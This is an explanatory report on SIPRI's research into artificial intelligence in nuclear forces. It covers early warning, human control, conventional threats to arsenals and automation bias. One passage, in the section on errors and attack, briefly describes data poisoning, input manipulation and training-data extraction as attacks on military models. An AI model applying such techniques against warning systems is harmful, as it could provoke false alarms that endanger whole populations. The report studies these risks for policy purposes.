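# SIPRI's research on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons since 2020

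## SIPRI's work after 2020 and the ideas it relies on

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, is an independent institute in Sweden that researches conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. It works from open sources and publishes a Yearbook with annual estimates of military spending, arms transfers and nuclear arsenals. By its count, nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. All nine have also shown interest in artificial intelligence (AI) for their armed forces, and SIPRI's researchers have spent several years studying what could happen when nuclear-armed states pursue military AI.

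SIPRI's first project on AI and nuclear weapons ran for two years, ending in June 2020, with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. SIPRI held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and a cross-regional one in New York. It published three volumes of essays and a final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues. In SIPRI's press release, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, lead author Vincent Boulanin took it as given that recent AI would be put to nuclear uses and said the open questions were when, how and by whom. He added that any answer was speculative because the nuclear-armed states had disclosed so little. The report concluded that rushed adoption could make nuclear weapons or their supporting systems fail, or open them to misuse,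 in ways that turn a crisis into a nuclear one. Competition over military AI could also worsen relations between states before any of them fielded a nuclear application. AI would probably not trigger a nuclear crisis by itself; regional trends, geopolitical tension and misread signals would also have to contribute. The report recommended openness about national AI programmes, joint work on AI safety, the use of AI in arms control, and concrete limits on AI in nuclear forces.

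### The papers since 2024

For the next few years SIPRI's researchers mostly wrote about AI and nuclear weapons indirectly, through related subjects. In November 2023 Lora Saalman, Larisa Saveleva Dovgal and Fei Su mapped cyber incidents involving missiles and satellites. That same month Su and Jingdong Yuan wrote about Chinese thinking on AI and nuclear command for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank. In February 2024 Nivedita Raju and Wilfred Wan published a paper on escalation where space systems and nuclear forces overlap, and in June Tytti Erästö, Su and Wan published one on undersea forces in the Indo-Pacific. SIPRI's later AI papers also discuss satellites, cyberattacks and submarines.

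SIPRI returned to AI itself in September 2024 with Vladislav Chernavskikh's background paper *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. Machine learning had advanced quickly since 2020, and Chernavskikh examined what it now made technically possible in nuclear forces and what might limit its use. The paper surveys official documents, defence journalism and other institutes' research. The German Federal Foreign Office funded it.

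In March, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) turned to rules in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, which had the same funder. No agreement deals solely with AI in nuclear weapons, so they read existing texts on military AI to see which measures could also apply to nuclear weapons. These texts included a 2021 Chinese position paper, a 2023 US-led declaration, a 2024 United Nations resolution and documents from the REAIM summits, international meetings on responsible military AI. The paper groups the measures under awareness-raising, responsibility, safety and security.

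Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer then looked at AI outside the nuclear forces in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, which SIPRI (2025) published in June with a Carnegie grant. In a conceptual analysis, they start from the usual division of escalation into deliberate, inadvertent (a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to) and accidental. They then consider software that advises commanders, and autonomy in conventional weapons that could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. They present the analysis as a first step and call for work on specific crisis scenarios.

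*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, October 2025) is the most wide-ranging of the later publications. It compares how states assess the risks and what they mean by human control over nuclear decisions, and then proposes measures. It draws on official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing, some of it in Chinese. The German Foreign Office funded the research and workshops, and many experts and officials took part in the project. The acknowledgements give no places or dates for the workshops, so less is publicly known about them than about those of the first project.

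In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, published in February, Saalman (2026) examined official sources and technical, media and industry reports for each country to provide a baseline for confidence-building talks among the three. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University supported the publication, and the German Foreign Office supported the research behind it. On 9 June 2026, SIPRI launched its new Yearbook at an open meeting of the Swedish Parliament's foreign affairs committee, where SIPRI experts spoke about nuclear arms control and military AI.

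### AI in the Yearbooks

Press reports on the 2025 Yearbook made AI sound like its main subject. NDTV put the most extreme case in its headline, *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"*. Mukherjee (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons?* for the Indian outlet NewsX, wrote that the main warning was against handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

SIPRI's release *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025) reports as its key finding that a new nuclear arms race is emerging while arms control weakens. Dan Smith, then SIPRI's director, saw AI as one of several technologies, along with cyber capabilities, space assets, missile defence and quantum technology, that were radically changing nuclear capabilities, deterrence and defence. He argued that as AI and other technologies speed up decisions in a crisis, a miscommunication, a misunderstanding or a technical accident becomes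 more likely to end in nuclear war. This argument applies even to a state that keeps its promise never to give a machine the launch decision.

A year later AI was, if anything, less prominent in the announcement. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) mentions AI by name only as the subject of a sample chapter and emphasizes states' growing reliance on nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026) says more about AI in the summary booklet, where it lists AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons and drone swarms among the means that armed forces now use routinely in war. Karim Haggag, Smith's successor, describes a nuclear order in which arms control between the largest powers has collapsed, the non-proliferation regime is under stress and American guarantees to allies are losing credibility. He thinks disruptive military technologies make this erosion worse,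 which is close to the 2020 position that AI aggravates a situation with other causes.

### From sensor warning to launch order

Most of the terms in these papers refer to parts of one chain of events. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket launch. Software works out what the object probably is and where it is heading, and passes the result to officers, who check it, ideally against another type of sensor such as a ground radar. If they believe the warning, they alert senior commanders, who brief the country's leader on what seems to be coming and the options. If the leader decides to launch, the order travels over protected links to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers, who verify it and carry it out.

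Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links in that chain. States define it differently. According to Su, Wan and colleagues, the American definition covers awareness, planning, decision making and the direction and management of forces, while in China the term refers mainly to the software of command systems. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that the leader alone can order a strike in France, Russia and the United States, but that China may require a collective decision.

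Early warning, the first step in the chain, has failed before. In 1983 Oko, a partly automated Soviet early-warning system, malfunctioned and falsely indicated an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, chose not to report an attack.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, typically because some of its submarines or mobile launchers would survive. A leader who trusts that capability can wait when a warning is doubtful, while one who expects to lose the missiles on the ground has a reason to fire them first. Launch on warning keeps this option open by allowing a state to fire its missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack, before it lands. US officials tend to prefer the term "launch under attack", meaning a launch after several independent sensors have confirmed the attack. Su, Wan and colleagues find the phrase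 misleading, since the missiles would still leave before any enemy warhead had exploded.

SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, most of them Russian or American. Chernavskikh and Palayer contrasted this with China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime and would need longer to fire. This difference may be shrinking. SIPRI now thinks both countries may occasionally put a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, and the United States has claimed that China may be moving towards launch on warning.

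All of this is supposed to protect strategic stability, which the papers define slightly differently. Su, Wan and colleagues define it as a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). Chernavskikh and Palayer include only crisis stability. The difference matters if, for example, AI improves image analysis and helps one state find another's mobile launchers. The second state might build more launchers, or it might become more willing to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing the ones it has. Under the narrower definition, only the greater willingness to fire early counts as instability, although building more launchers is probably the more common reaction.

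### Rule-based and advanced AI

Software has been part of this chain since the cold war. The Soviet Union and the United States built in rule-based AI, in which developers write the rules and the system applies them. A simplified rule might classify a heat source as a missile if it is above a given brightness and climbs along a given path. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can find out why an alarm went off by looking up the rule.

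The drawback is rigidity. The rule will be triggered by anything that satisfies it, including a faulty reading its author did not anticipate, and it will miss a new missile whose signature falls outside it. Someone has to keep rewriting the rules as conditions change. For this reason, as Chernavskikh explains, such systems do narrow jobs: combining data from several sensors, identifying a launch and its trajectory, transmitting launch orders, and helping to aim and guide missiles.

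In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of rules. During training, an algorithm repeatedly processes a large data set and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store the statistical patterns it has found, until the outputs are close to the expected ones. The model then applies those parameters to new data, a step called inference. Some models continue to adjust after deployment. A detector trained this way might recognize a launch that no written rule describes, but its errors can't be traced to a written rule either.

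Deep learning is the form of machine learning behind most of the recent progress. It uses large neural networks, which capture more complicated relationships in the data, and it is good at recognizing images, speech and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. Large general-purpose models, or foundation models, grew out of it after Google introduced a network design called the transformer in 2017. Transformers improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. Developers train a foundation model on a massive and varied body of data, and can then adapt it to a particular job with a much smaller set. The same model could therefore be used to summarize intelligence reports in one office and run war games in another. Foundation models typically have billions of parameters, which makes it hard to trace how a given input led to a given output.

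SIPRI uses the term "advanced AI" for both deep learning and general-purpose models, and its later papers are about the introduction of this technology into nuclear forces. Chernavskikh was writing in 2024 about the models then behind ChatGPT. Their successors are far more capable but learn in the same basic way, so the distinction between advanced AI and older systems still holds. It does not separate safe systems from unsafe ones, since Oko raised its false alarm decades before deep learning.

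### Inference from open sources

Nuclear-armed states say very little about AI in their nuclear forces, so SIPRI's researchers have to infer most of it. Chernavskikh acknowledges that secrecy severely limits information on plans and practices, and that evidence from military AI in general offers only clues. A typical inference starts from a purchase and proceeds by reasonable steps, but establishes only a possibility. For example, an American intelligence agency invests in machine learning for satellite imagery, which can reveal missile silos and mobile launchers, so the investment may bear on another state's nuclear forces.

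It can also lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate the use of AI in a state's nuclear forces. A government may welcome advanced AI in its conventional forces but keep it out of its nuclear ones, where experts cited by Chernavskikh expect states to stay with rule-based systems because the consequences of a failure would be so severe. A government may also have a classified programme that it has never disclosed. The problem is likely to get worse, since SIPRI reported in June 2026 that nuclear-armed states have been becoming more secretive. Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would stop as well.

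Uneven disclosure makes comparisons between countries particularly difficult. Where governments are silent, Saalman relies on technical, media and industry reports. In the resulting survey, the United States publishes the most on AI and nuclear weapons, China is a distant second, and Indian officials are reluctant to discuss nuclear applications at all. The long American list may reflect openness as much as progress. Some entries are also only loosely related to nuclear weapons. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, a drone with an AI pilot, is included because it could fly in support of nuclear platforms.

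The evidence about what states think is even thinner than the evidence about what they own. Su, Wan and colleagues rely largely on retired officers and academics for India, and partly on studies from Western institutes for Russia. They also report objections that officials of non-nuclear-armed states raised in private, which readers cannot check.

The five publications are also not independent of one another. Chernavskikh worked on four of them, Saalman and Su had already helped to write the 2020 report, and the later papers cite the earlier ones. Their agreement therefore mostly reflects the views of one small group. They contain no original experiments, and other researchers ran the tests of language models in simulated crises that they cite.

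## What AI could do in and around nuclear forces, and what limits it

A nuclear-armed state could use advanced AI at almost every step between a satellite's first warning and a launch order. It could also use AI in conventional forces that protect its own nuclear weapons or threaten another state's. Chernavskikh collected examples of both in 2024. Most were plans, purchases or experiments with narrow tasks, and he cautioned that none amounted to a fully operational advanced AI capability.

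### The tasks

Early warning and surveillance are obvious places to start using AI because they produce more data than analysts can look at. India planned 50 surveillance satellites with AI and was studying deep learning for radar. Rhombus Power, an American company, said it had alerted US government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches, but the company is the only source for this claim. Software that spots launch preparations can also find launchers, so it is hard to improve a state's early warning without also improving its ability to strike first.

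Armed forces were mostly trying out language models for decision support. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to study generative AI, and parts of the US military were testing models that summarize text or help run war games. China's army reportedly used Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the technology company Baidu, in combat simulations. France's atomic energy commission, which also designs the country's warheads, was working with the arms manufacturer Thales on models for military intelligence and command. None of these projects was specifically nuclear.

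In targeting and guidance, AI is attractive because it could let a weapon navigate or recognize its target without a link to an operator. The United States has begun producing the B-21, a nuclear-capable bomber designed to fly with or without a crew. North Korean leader Kim Jong Un has called for AI in underwater drones, including nuclear torpedoes, and Russia has been testing its own nuclear torpedo, Poseidon.

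Missile defence needs software that can follow cruise and hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight. The Pentagon was looking at AI for this purpose, and Russia was reportedly developing an AI control system for its S-500 air-defence missiles. A good enough defence could stop the few missiles an adversary has left after a first strike, so the adversary may see it as a threat to its ability to retaliate.

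Submarine hunting could matter most, because submarines are usually the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Machine learning can pick out a submarine's faint sound in large volumes of sonar data. In 2024 the US Navy and a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology announced a system for detecting underwater threats, which they had built in a year by adding commercial software to existing underwater drones. Australia, Britain and the United States were working together to analyse sonar data faster so they could track Chinese submarines, and China's navy had invested in an underwater drone for hunting submarines.

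### What is documented in China, India and the United States

Saalman's 2026 survey gives many more examples, but few come from the nuclear forces themselves. The firmest nuclear examples are in laboratories and factories. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, already uses AI for modelling and simulation. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories would use its models for research and nuclear weapons security, and that one model would run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In India, the director of a defence research laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory used AI to streamline missile production, including that of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. Researchers at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the centre of Chinese warhead research, have published work using deep learning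 to simulate debris from very fast collisions.

A second set of examples involves aircraft and missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Saalman reports signs that the US Air Force uses AI to help maintain its B-52H bombers and plan their missions. She links India's Rafale fighters to a Thales processor that handles aerial images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. She also discusses China's DF-26, a missile that can strike moving ships, but says only that AI pattern recognition "would" improve its precision.

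The remaining systems are conventional, or at least have no stated nuclear role. In 2022 China added AI to its Jilin-1 commercial observation satellite, which reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. If "precision" is used in the technical sense, one in 20 of those identifications was wrong, and the figure does not measure how many objects the satellite missed. The same year another Chinese satellite with AI tracked an American aircraft carrier. India is developing the Ghatak, a stealthy combat drone with no defined nuclear mission.

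The executive summary is more confident than the chapters behind it. According to the summary, China "has integrated" precision guidance in the DF-26, but the chapter presents this only as a possibility. Saalman also infers from France's upgrades to its own Mirage fighters that India's older ones may have some AI. She finds no explicit mention of AI on the US Trident submarine missile, and the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt. A US Air Force centre lists command and communications equipment only as having potential for AI. None of this clearly documents a learning system in an operational nuclear warning or launch chain, although a secret one could exist.

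### Errors, opacity and attack

Chernavskikh's first, technical explanation for this caution is that foundation models hallucinate. They confidently produce wrong outputs that nothing in their training data supports. A language model may invent a fact, and a vision model may misidentify an object in a satellite image. The CIA's chief technology officer suggested treating generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend".

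AI models have become much more capable since 2024, but early warning requires a very low error rate. If a detector examines 1,000 rocket launches and other heat sources a year and mistakes one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack, it will raise a false alarm about once a decade. No state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm such a detector had raised so far would have been false. A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's, but less if the same model interprets data from both.

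Officers who can't see why a model raised an alarm may ignore a correct warning or act on a false one. Techniques for explaining a model's outputs existed in 2024, but they somewhat reduced performance. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry named poor transparency and robustness among the main obstacles to using AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the country's land-based nuclear missiles. Interpretability research has advanced since 2024, but an officer with a few minutes to judge an alarm needs an immediate and reliable explanation, which is much harder to achieve than a useful finding in a laboratory.

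An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples from which a model learns. In input manipulation, the attacker changes the inputs a model receives after deployment, for instance by disguising an object so that the software misclassifies it. Attackers may also be able to extract classified training data from a model. Defences exist, but Chernavskikh notes that hardening a system against manipulation often makes it worse at detecting new threats. That weakens one of its main advantages over rule-based software. In October 2025 Su, Wan and colleagues still listed corrupted training data among the dangers for nuclear command systems.

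### Old systems and missing crises

Even if a foundation model were reliable, connecting it to older military systems would probably require extensive changes to them, and a nuclear force has good reason not to alter equipment that works. This limit seems to have eased little. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that there was still a gap to bridge before AI could become part of the architecture of nuclear systems.

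The shortage of crisis data is more fundamental because better algorithms cannot fix it. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, and there have been few nuclear crises, most of them between two superpowers in a world with fewer nuclear-armed states. A model that advises leaders in a crisis would therefore have very little relevant experience to learn from. Developers can simulate crises, but the simulations contain their designers' assumptions about how leaders behave. Language models have plenty of text to learn from, but Saalman points out that it includes more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

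Chernavskikh applies this objection to decision support. It is much weaker for detection, because states regularly test missiles and launch satellites, so a warning system can learn from real launches. Secrecy also hinders both uses. Few people are allowed to see classified nuclear data, even inside a government, which makes a model trained on it harder to check. The American laboratories have responded by installing the model where the data is held and working with OpenAI researchers who have security clearances.

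Deliberate ambiguity in nuclear doctrine may be the hardest of these limits to overcome. Governments make their red lines clear enough to deter an attack but vague enough to keep their options open. A model may therefore be used to find a threshold that the other state has intentionally hidden, or that its leader has not yet chosen. More data about that state's official statements won't help much in either case.

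### Chips, data and talent

Resource limits have changed the most. In 2024 Chernavskikh reported, citing a 2021 study, that the United States and allied states and regions accounted for 92 per cent of the value of the global semiconductor supply chain. The United States alone accounted for 39 per cent. By the end of 2023, developers in the United States had created 109 foundation models, compared with 20 in China and 8 in Britain. He concluded that some nuclear-armed states might find advanced AI uneconomic, or not useful enough to justify the cost. Russia had already scaled back its AI plans after Western sanctions cut its access to foreign hardware.

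Those counts matter less once a state can use a model that someone else has built. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt them. According to Saalman, China's army now uses models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, for non-combat support. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one, and Chernavskikh himself expected military systems to work without the most advanced chips. Access to capable models therefore limits states much less than it did in 2024, perhaps especially Russia, Pakistan and North Korea.

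Access to chips still limits how many models a state can run and whether it can train its own. The Trump administration dropped a planned extension of export controls in May 2025 but issued guidance against using American chips to train Chinese models. Expertise remains scarce even in the United States, where Cotton told the Senate that his command needed data scientists who knew AI.

Downloading a model also makes the security problem worse, because a government cannot easily verify what went into its training and may introduce someone else's errors or a deliberate weakness into its own systems. That risk may be tolerable in an office that summarizes documents, but it is much harder to accept in a missile-warning centre. A state that wants a trustworthy model there may still have to train it at home, which requires chips, data and people.

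### How conventional AI can threaten nuclear forces

A government that keeps advanced AI out of its nuclear forces could still face nuclear risks from AI. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe two ways this could happen, besides advisory software influencing commanders.

Entanglement is the sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear missions. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles with either kind of warhead. If a state used AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on such a satellite, hoping to weaken its enemy's conventional defences, the victim would also lose part of its nuclear warning and might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Entanglement is much older than AI, but AI could lead either side to believe that an attack of this kind would work.

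AI could also aid conventional counterforce, the use of non-nuclear weapons to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. A mobile launcher survives by moving before the enemy can find and strike it. Software that searches images in seconds shortens the time available to move, and an autonomous weapon could continue the search after launch. If these tools work well enough, the better-equipped state could be tempted to attack, and its opponent to fire first.

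Fear alone can start this process. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in 2018 that AI could upset the balance between major powers just by making retaliation less credible. They reported Chinese and Russian concern about American technology for tracking mobile launchers. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors could expose American submarines, which also rely on staying hidden, and suggested mobile land-based missiles as a possible remedy.

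Some analysts think India is already moving towards launch on warning. Su, Wan and colleagues note that India now stores some Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to keep warheads attached, and has reportedly negotiated with Russia for a long-range warning radar. But they acknowledge that nobody has directly linked AI to these efforts, so AI is at most one of several pressures behind them.

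### The strike near Rawalpindi

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought briefly after an attack in Kashmir killed 26 tourists. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. The base was one of 11 military installations India targeted, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025).

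Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later told a Pakistani news channel that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile might be nuclear. India's NDTV reported the statement in *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*, and Su, Wan and colleagues repeat the figure. It is one politician's account, and *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* treats it as an unverified perception. By comparison, a Soviet intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organization.

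Su, Wan and colleagues say the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. Their source is *Crisis by Confusion*, an article by Zahir Kazmi for the Pakistani think tank CISS. Kazmi is arms control adviser to the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. He writes that such upgrades are "reportedly being explored" and considers what would follow if they were already in place. He mentions AI-enhanced guidance as a fact only in his conclusion and gives no evidence for it, so the case is weak support for a claim about AI.

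The BrahMos incident is better evidence for entanglement, though India and Pakistan disagree about that too. Kazmi argues that the BrahMos could carry a small nuclear warhead and that India has assigned BrahMos-armed aircraft to its nuclear command. Indian analysts maintain that their country's cruise missiles are non-nuclear, and the BrahMos currently has a conventional role, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. Pakistan's officers could not have told whether the missile was nuclear or conventional by watching it approach.

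Su, Wan and colleagues argue that the short warning gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. It might well do so, but the benefit would be limited. The BrahMos flies at roughly a kilometre a second, so a warning of 30 to 45 seconds covers only the last 30 to 45 kilometres of its flight. Better sensors and software might detect the missile earlier, but they could not show which warhead it carried, so Pakistan would still have to guess India's intentions from everything else it knew.

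### Drones against Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine's attacks on Russia are a clearer example of conventional weapons that use some AI damaging a nuclear force. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones with AI for navigation and target recognition hit early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. The largest operation struck several Russian airfields in June 2025. Wilfred Wan, in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, says it damaged more than 40 strategic bombers, though wartime counts may be unreliable. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed beyond what surprise and cheap drones made possible.

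A state that loses bombers has fewer weapons with which to retaliate. If it loses a radar, it may have only its satellites to check a warning against, which may make a false alarm harder to dismiss. In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to give more weight to attacks from the air and space as grounds for nuclear use, and explicitly included drones.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Wan thinks the outcome could have been far worse if Moscow had seen the June operation as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. That is possible, but Russia still had its submarines, silos and mobile missiles, so it had no urgent need to use its remaining bombers before losing them.

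### Which arsenals are exposed

Chernavskikh and Palayer accept that this resilience is likely to last for some time. Even with AI, an attacker would need a great many weapons to destroy submarines at sea, hardened silos and scattered air bases at once. They expect large, diverse arsenals to remain relatively secure, but consider smaller, less varied ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, more vulnerable.

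A large force is much harder to destroy completely than a small one, but nearly perfect tracking would greatly reduce that advantage. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all of them is about 35 per cent against 10 launchers and about 1 in 38,000 against 100. If better tracking raises the chance for each launcher to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90 per cent against the small force and 37 per cent against the large one. Real attempts would not be independent, since a model that recognizes one launcher will probably recognize others of the same type, and a model that mistakes a decoy for a launcher once may do so repeatedly.

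The defender can exploit that last weakness. Chen and Zhu suggested deceiving or attacking the enemy's sensors. Input manipulation, which endangers a state's own warning system, can also help it hide its launchers. An attacker who needs to find every weapon can tolerate few of the resulting errors.

Warhead counts are only a rough guide to how safe an arsenal is from a first strike, because one hit can destroy several warheads stored together. Kristensen and Korda (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, estimate that Pakistan has about 170 warheads and could have around 200 by the late 2020s. The number of separate places an attacker would have to find and hit matters more. China has been adding such places by building more silos. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that one reason for China's build-up is probably concern about American conventional weapons, which China expects to become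 more autonomous. If so, AI is already contributing to larger arsenals, although no state has shown that it can find every launcher.

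## What human control over nuclear weapons means

Governments have responded to the risks of AI in nuclear forces mainly by promising that humans will stay in control. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some version of this promise: Britain, China, France, Pakistan and the United States. They have not agreed on which steps humans must control, or on what a person must know and be able to do to be in control.

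### From the 2022 paper to the Biden–Xi statement

In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognizes five nuclear weapon states and bars other members from acquiring the weapons. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan note that the three states also promised procedures to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their options. The second promise does not mention AI but may matter as much as the first.

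The United States then sought wider support by putting the sentence on human control into a February 2023 draft declaration on responsible military AI. It removed the sentence before opening the final text for endorsement that November. The State Department said consultations with allies had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion". Su, Wan and colleagues add that officials of non-nuclear-armed states had questioned the principle itself.

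The sentence reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action from the second REAIM summit. More than 60 countries endorsed this non-binding text, including Pakistan and the three states that had written the 2022 paper. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. In November, however, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and made a narrower commitment, affirming the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

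### What the words cover

Under the Biden–Xi wording, a government could automate the warning, the threat assessment, the list of options and the transmission of the order, as long as a human decided whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 wording also covers those other steps, but only if they are "critical", and no state has fully specified which ones are.

The terms for the human role are just as imprecise. A human is "in the loop" if a system cannot take a given action until a person decides. A human is "on the loop" if the system can act by itself but a person supervises it and can stop it. The difference would matter greatly for a nuclear launch, because a supervisor who was confused or cut off from communications would in effect approve the launch by doing nothing.

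The United States uses the term "human judgement" for conventional weapons. Pentagon policy requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but they need not supervise a weapon until it hits. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the policy, avoids the word "loop" here because it suggests constant supervision, which is nearly impossible in practice. For example, a guided missile often steers itself after a person fires it.

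The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the international debate on autonomous weapons, which states have been negotiating about since 2014. It has no agreed definition, but it is meant to describe how well people control a weapon as well as whether they control it. According to a 2024 UN report on those talks, states think operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation, and the ability to exercise judgement, to limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, and to interrupt or switch off the system. Crews cannot call back a ballistic missile, so most of this control would have to come before the launch.

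### National positions

The United States has the most detailed position. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Saalman points out that this standard, which is stricter than the one for conventional weapons, may be hard to apply to systems that can carry either kind. For example, if the same software plans conventional and nuclear missions for a B-52H bomber, it is unclear which standard its developers should follow.

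General Cotton repeated the nuclear promise to the Senate in March 2025, two months into President Donald Trump's second term. The administration published no new nuclear posture review that year, and Saalman found in February 2026 that it had not explicitly overturned the 2022 language. She still considers the American position unsettled because the administration had removed other restrictions on AI and put competitiveness first. The next president can also easily replace a posture review. In 2023 members of Congress introduced bills that would have put a limit into law by barring federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system not subject to "meaningful human control".

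China's wording has varied. In 2021 it told the UN that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, without saying which systems were relevant. The 2024 statement with Biden named nuclear weapons. In November 2025 a Chinese white paper on arms control returned to "relevant weapons systems", and its English version introduced the term "human primacy". Saalman reads this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. But the white paper covers military AI in general, and the broader phrase can include nuclear weapons, so the wording is weak evidence that China has retreated from Xi's 2024 statement.

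Russia has taken no clear official position. The best evidence of its view is a December 2024 newspaper interview with Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands the country's land-based nuclear missiles. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology for automating even some routine operations was not fully developed. He also said that nuclear weapons require "constant human attention" because of their power. The second remark sounds like a principle, but the first depends on the state of the technology and so could change. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has objected to any discussion of "meaningful" control or of degrees of human involvement.

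India says even less about human control over nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it told the UN talks that human judgement and oversight are essential in using autonomous weapons, but it did not mention nuclear weapons. Saalman describes a "concerted refusal" by Indian envoys to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, though the interviews she cites date from 2018. Retired officers have been more open, and one 2023 article urged India to declare that it would never let AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously. Israel and North Korea have no clear official position either.

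Su, Wan and colleagues write that the five nuclear weapon states recognized by the NPT have "broadly accepted" human control as an implicit norm. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that Russia, one of the five, has no clear official stance. According to the Western studies they cite, Russian experts seem to favour keeping humans in charge, but those experts' views don't bind the Russian government.

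A state may also see an advantage in refusing to commit itself to human control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system backs it, because a human has less opportunity to back down. A weaker state that doubts its deterrent could find this attractive.

### A leader with minutes to decide

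Suppose that during a crisis a satellite detects several harmless sources of heat, and a machine-learning model wrongly classifies them as ballistic missiles that will land in 12 minutes. The duty officers have two minutes to check. They can't see how the model produced that classification, but it has been right in every exercise, so they confirm the warning. Another program lists three possible responses and recommends one. The leader has four minutes to read the summary, accepts the recommendation and personally gives the order.

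This case satisfies the Biden–Xi statement because a human made the decision. It may even satisfy the 2022 promise, since officers confirmed the warning and crews carried out the order. But nobody in the chain had a good opportunity to find the mistake.

Chernavskikh and Palayer describe this danger in SIPRI's June 2025 paper, arguing that decision-support software affects the risk of escalation more by undermining the conditions in which humans can contribute than by removing humans. Their paper is about AI outside nuclear systems, but the argument applies at least as well to nuclear warning.

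One of their reasons is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutinizing it. In the earlier example, a detector raises one false alarm a decade. If officers recognize 90 per cent of false alarms, one will reach the leader about once a century. If they trust the detector so much that they recognize only 20 per cent, one will reach the leader every 12 or 13 years, even though there is still a human in the loop.

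The bias is harder to correct when officers don't know how a model reached its answer, because they have little basis for questioning it. Wording and layout can also influence them. Officers are likely to react differently to a screen that shows "missile attack" in red than to one that shows three possible explanations with a probability for each, even if the same model produced both.

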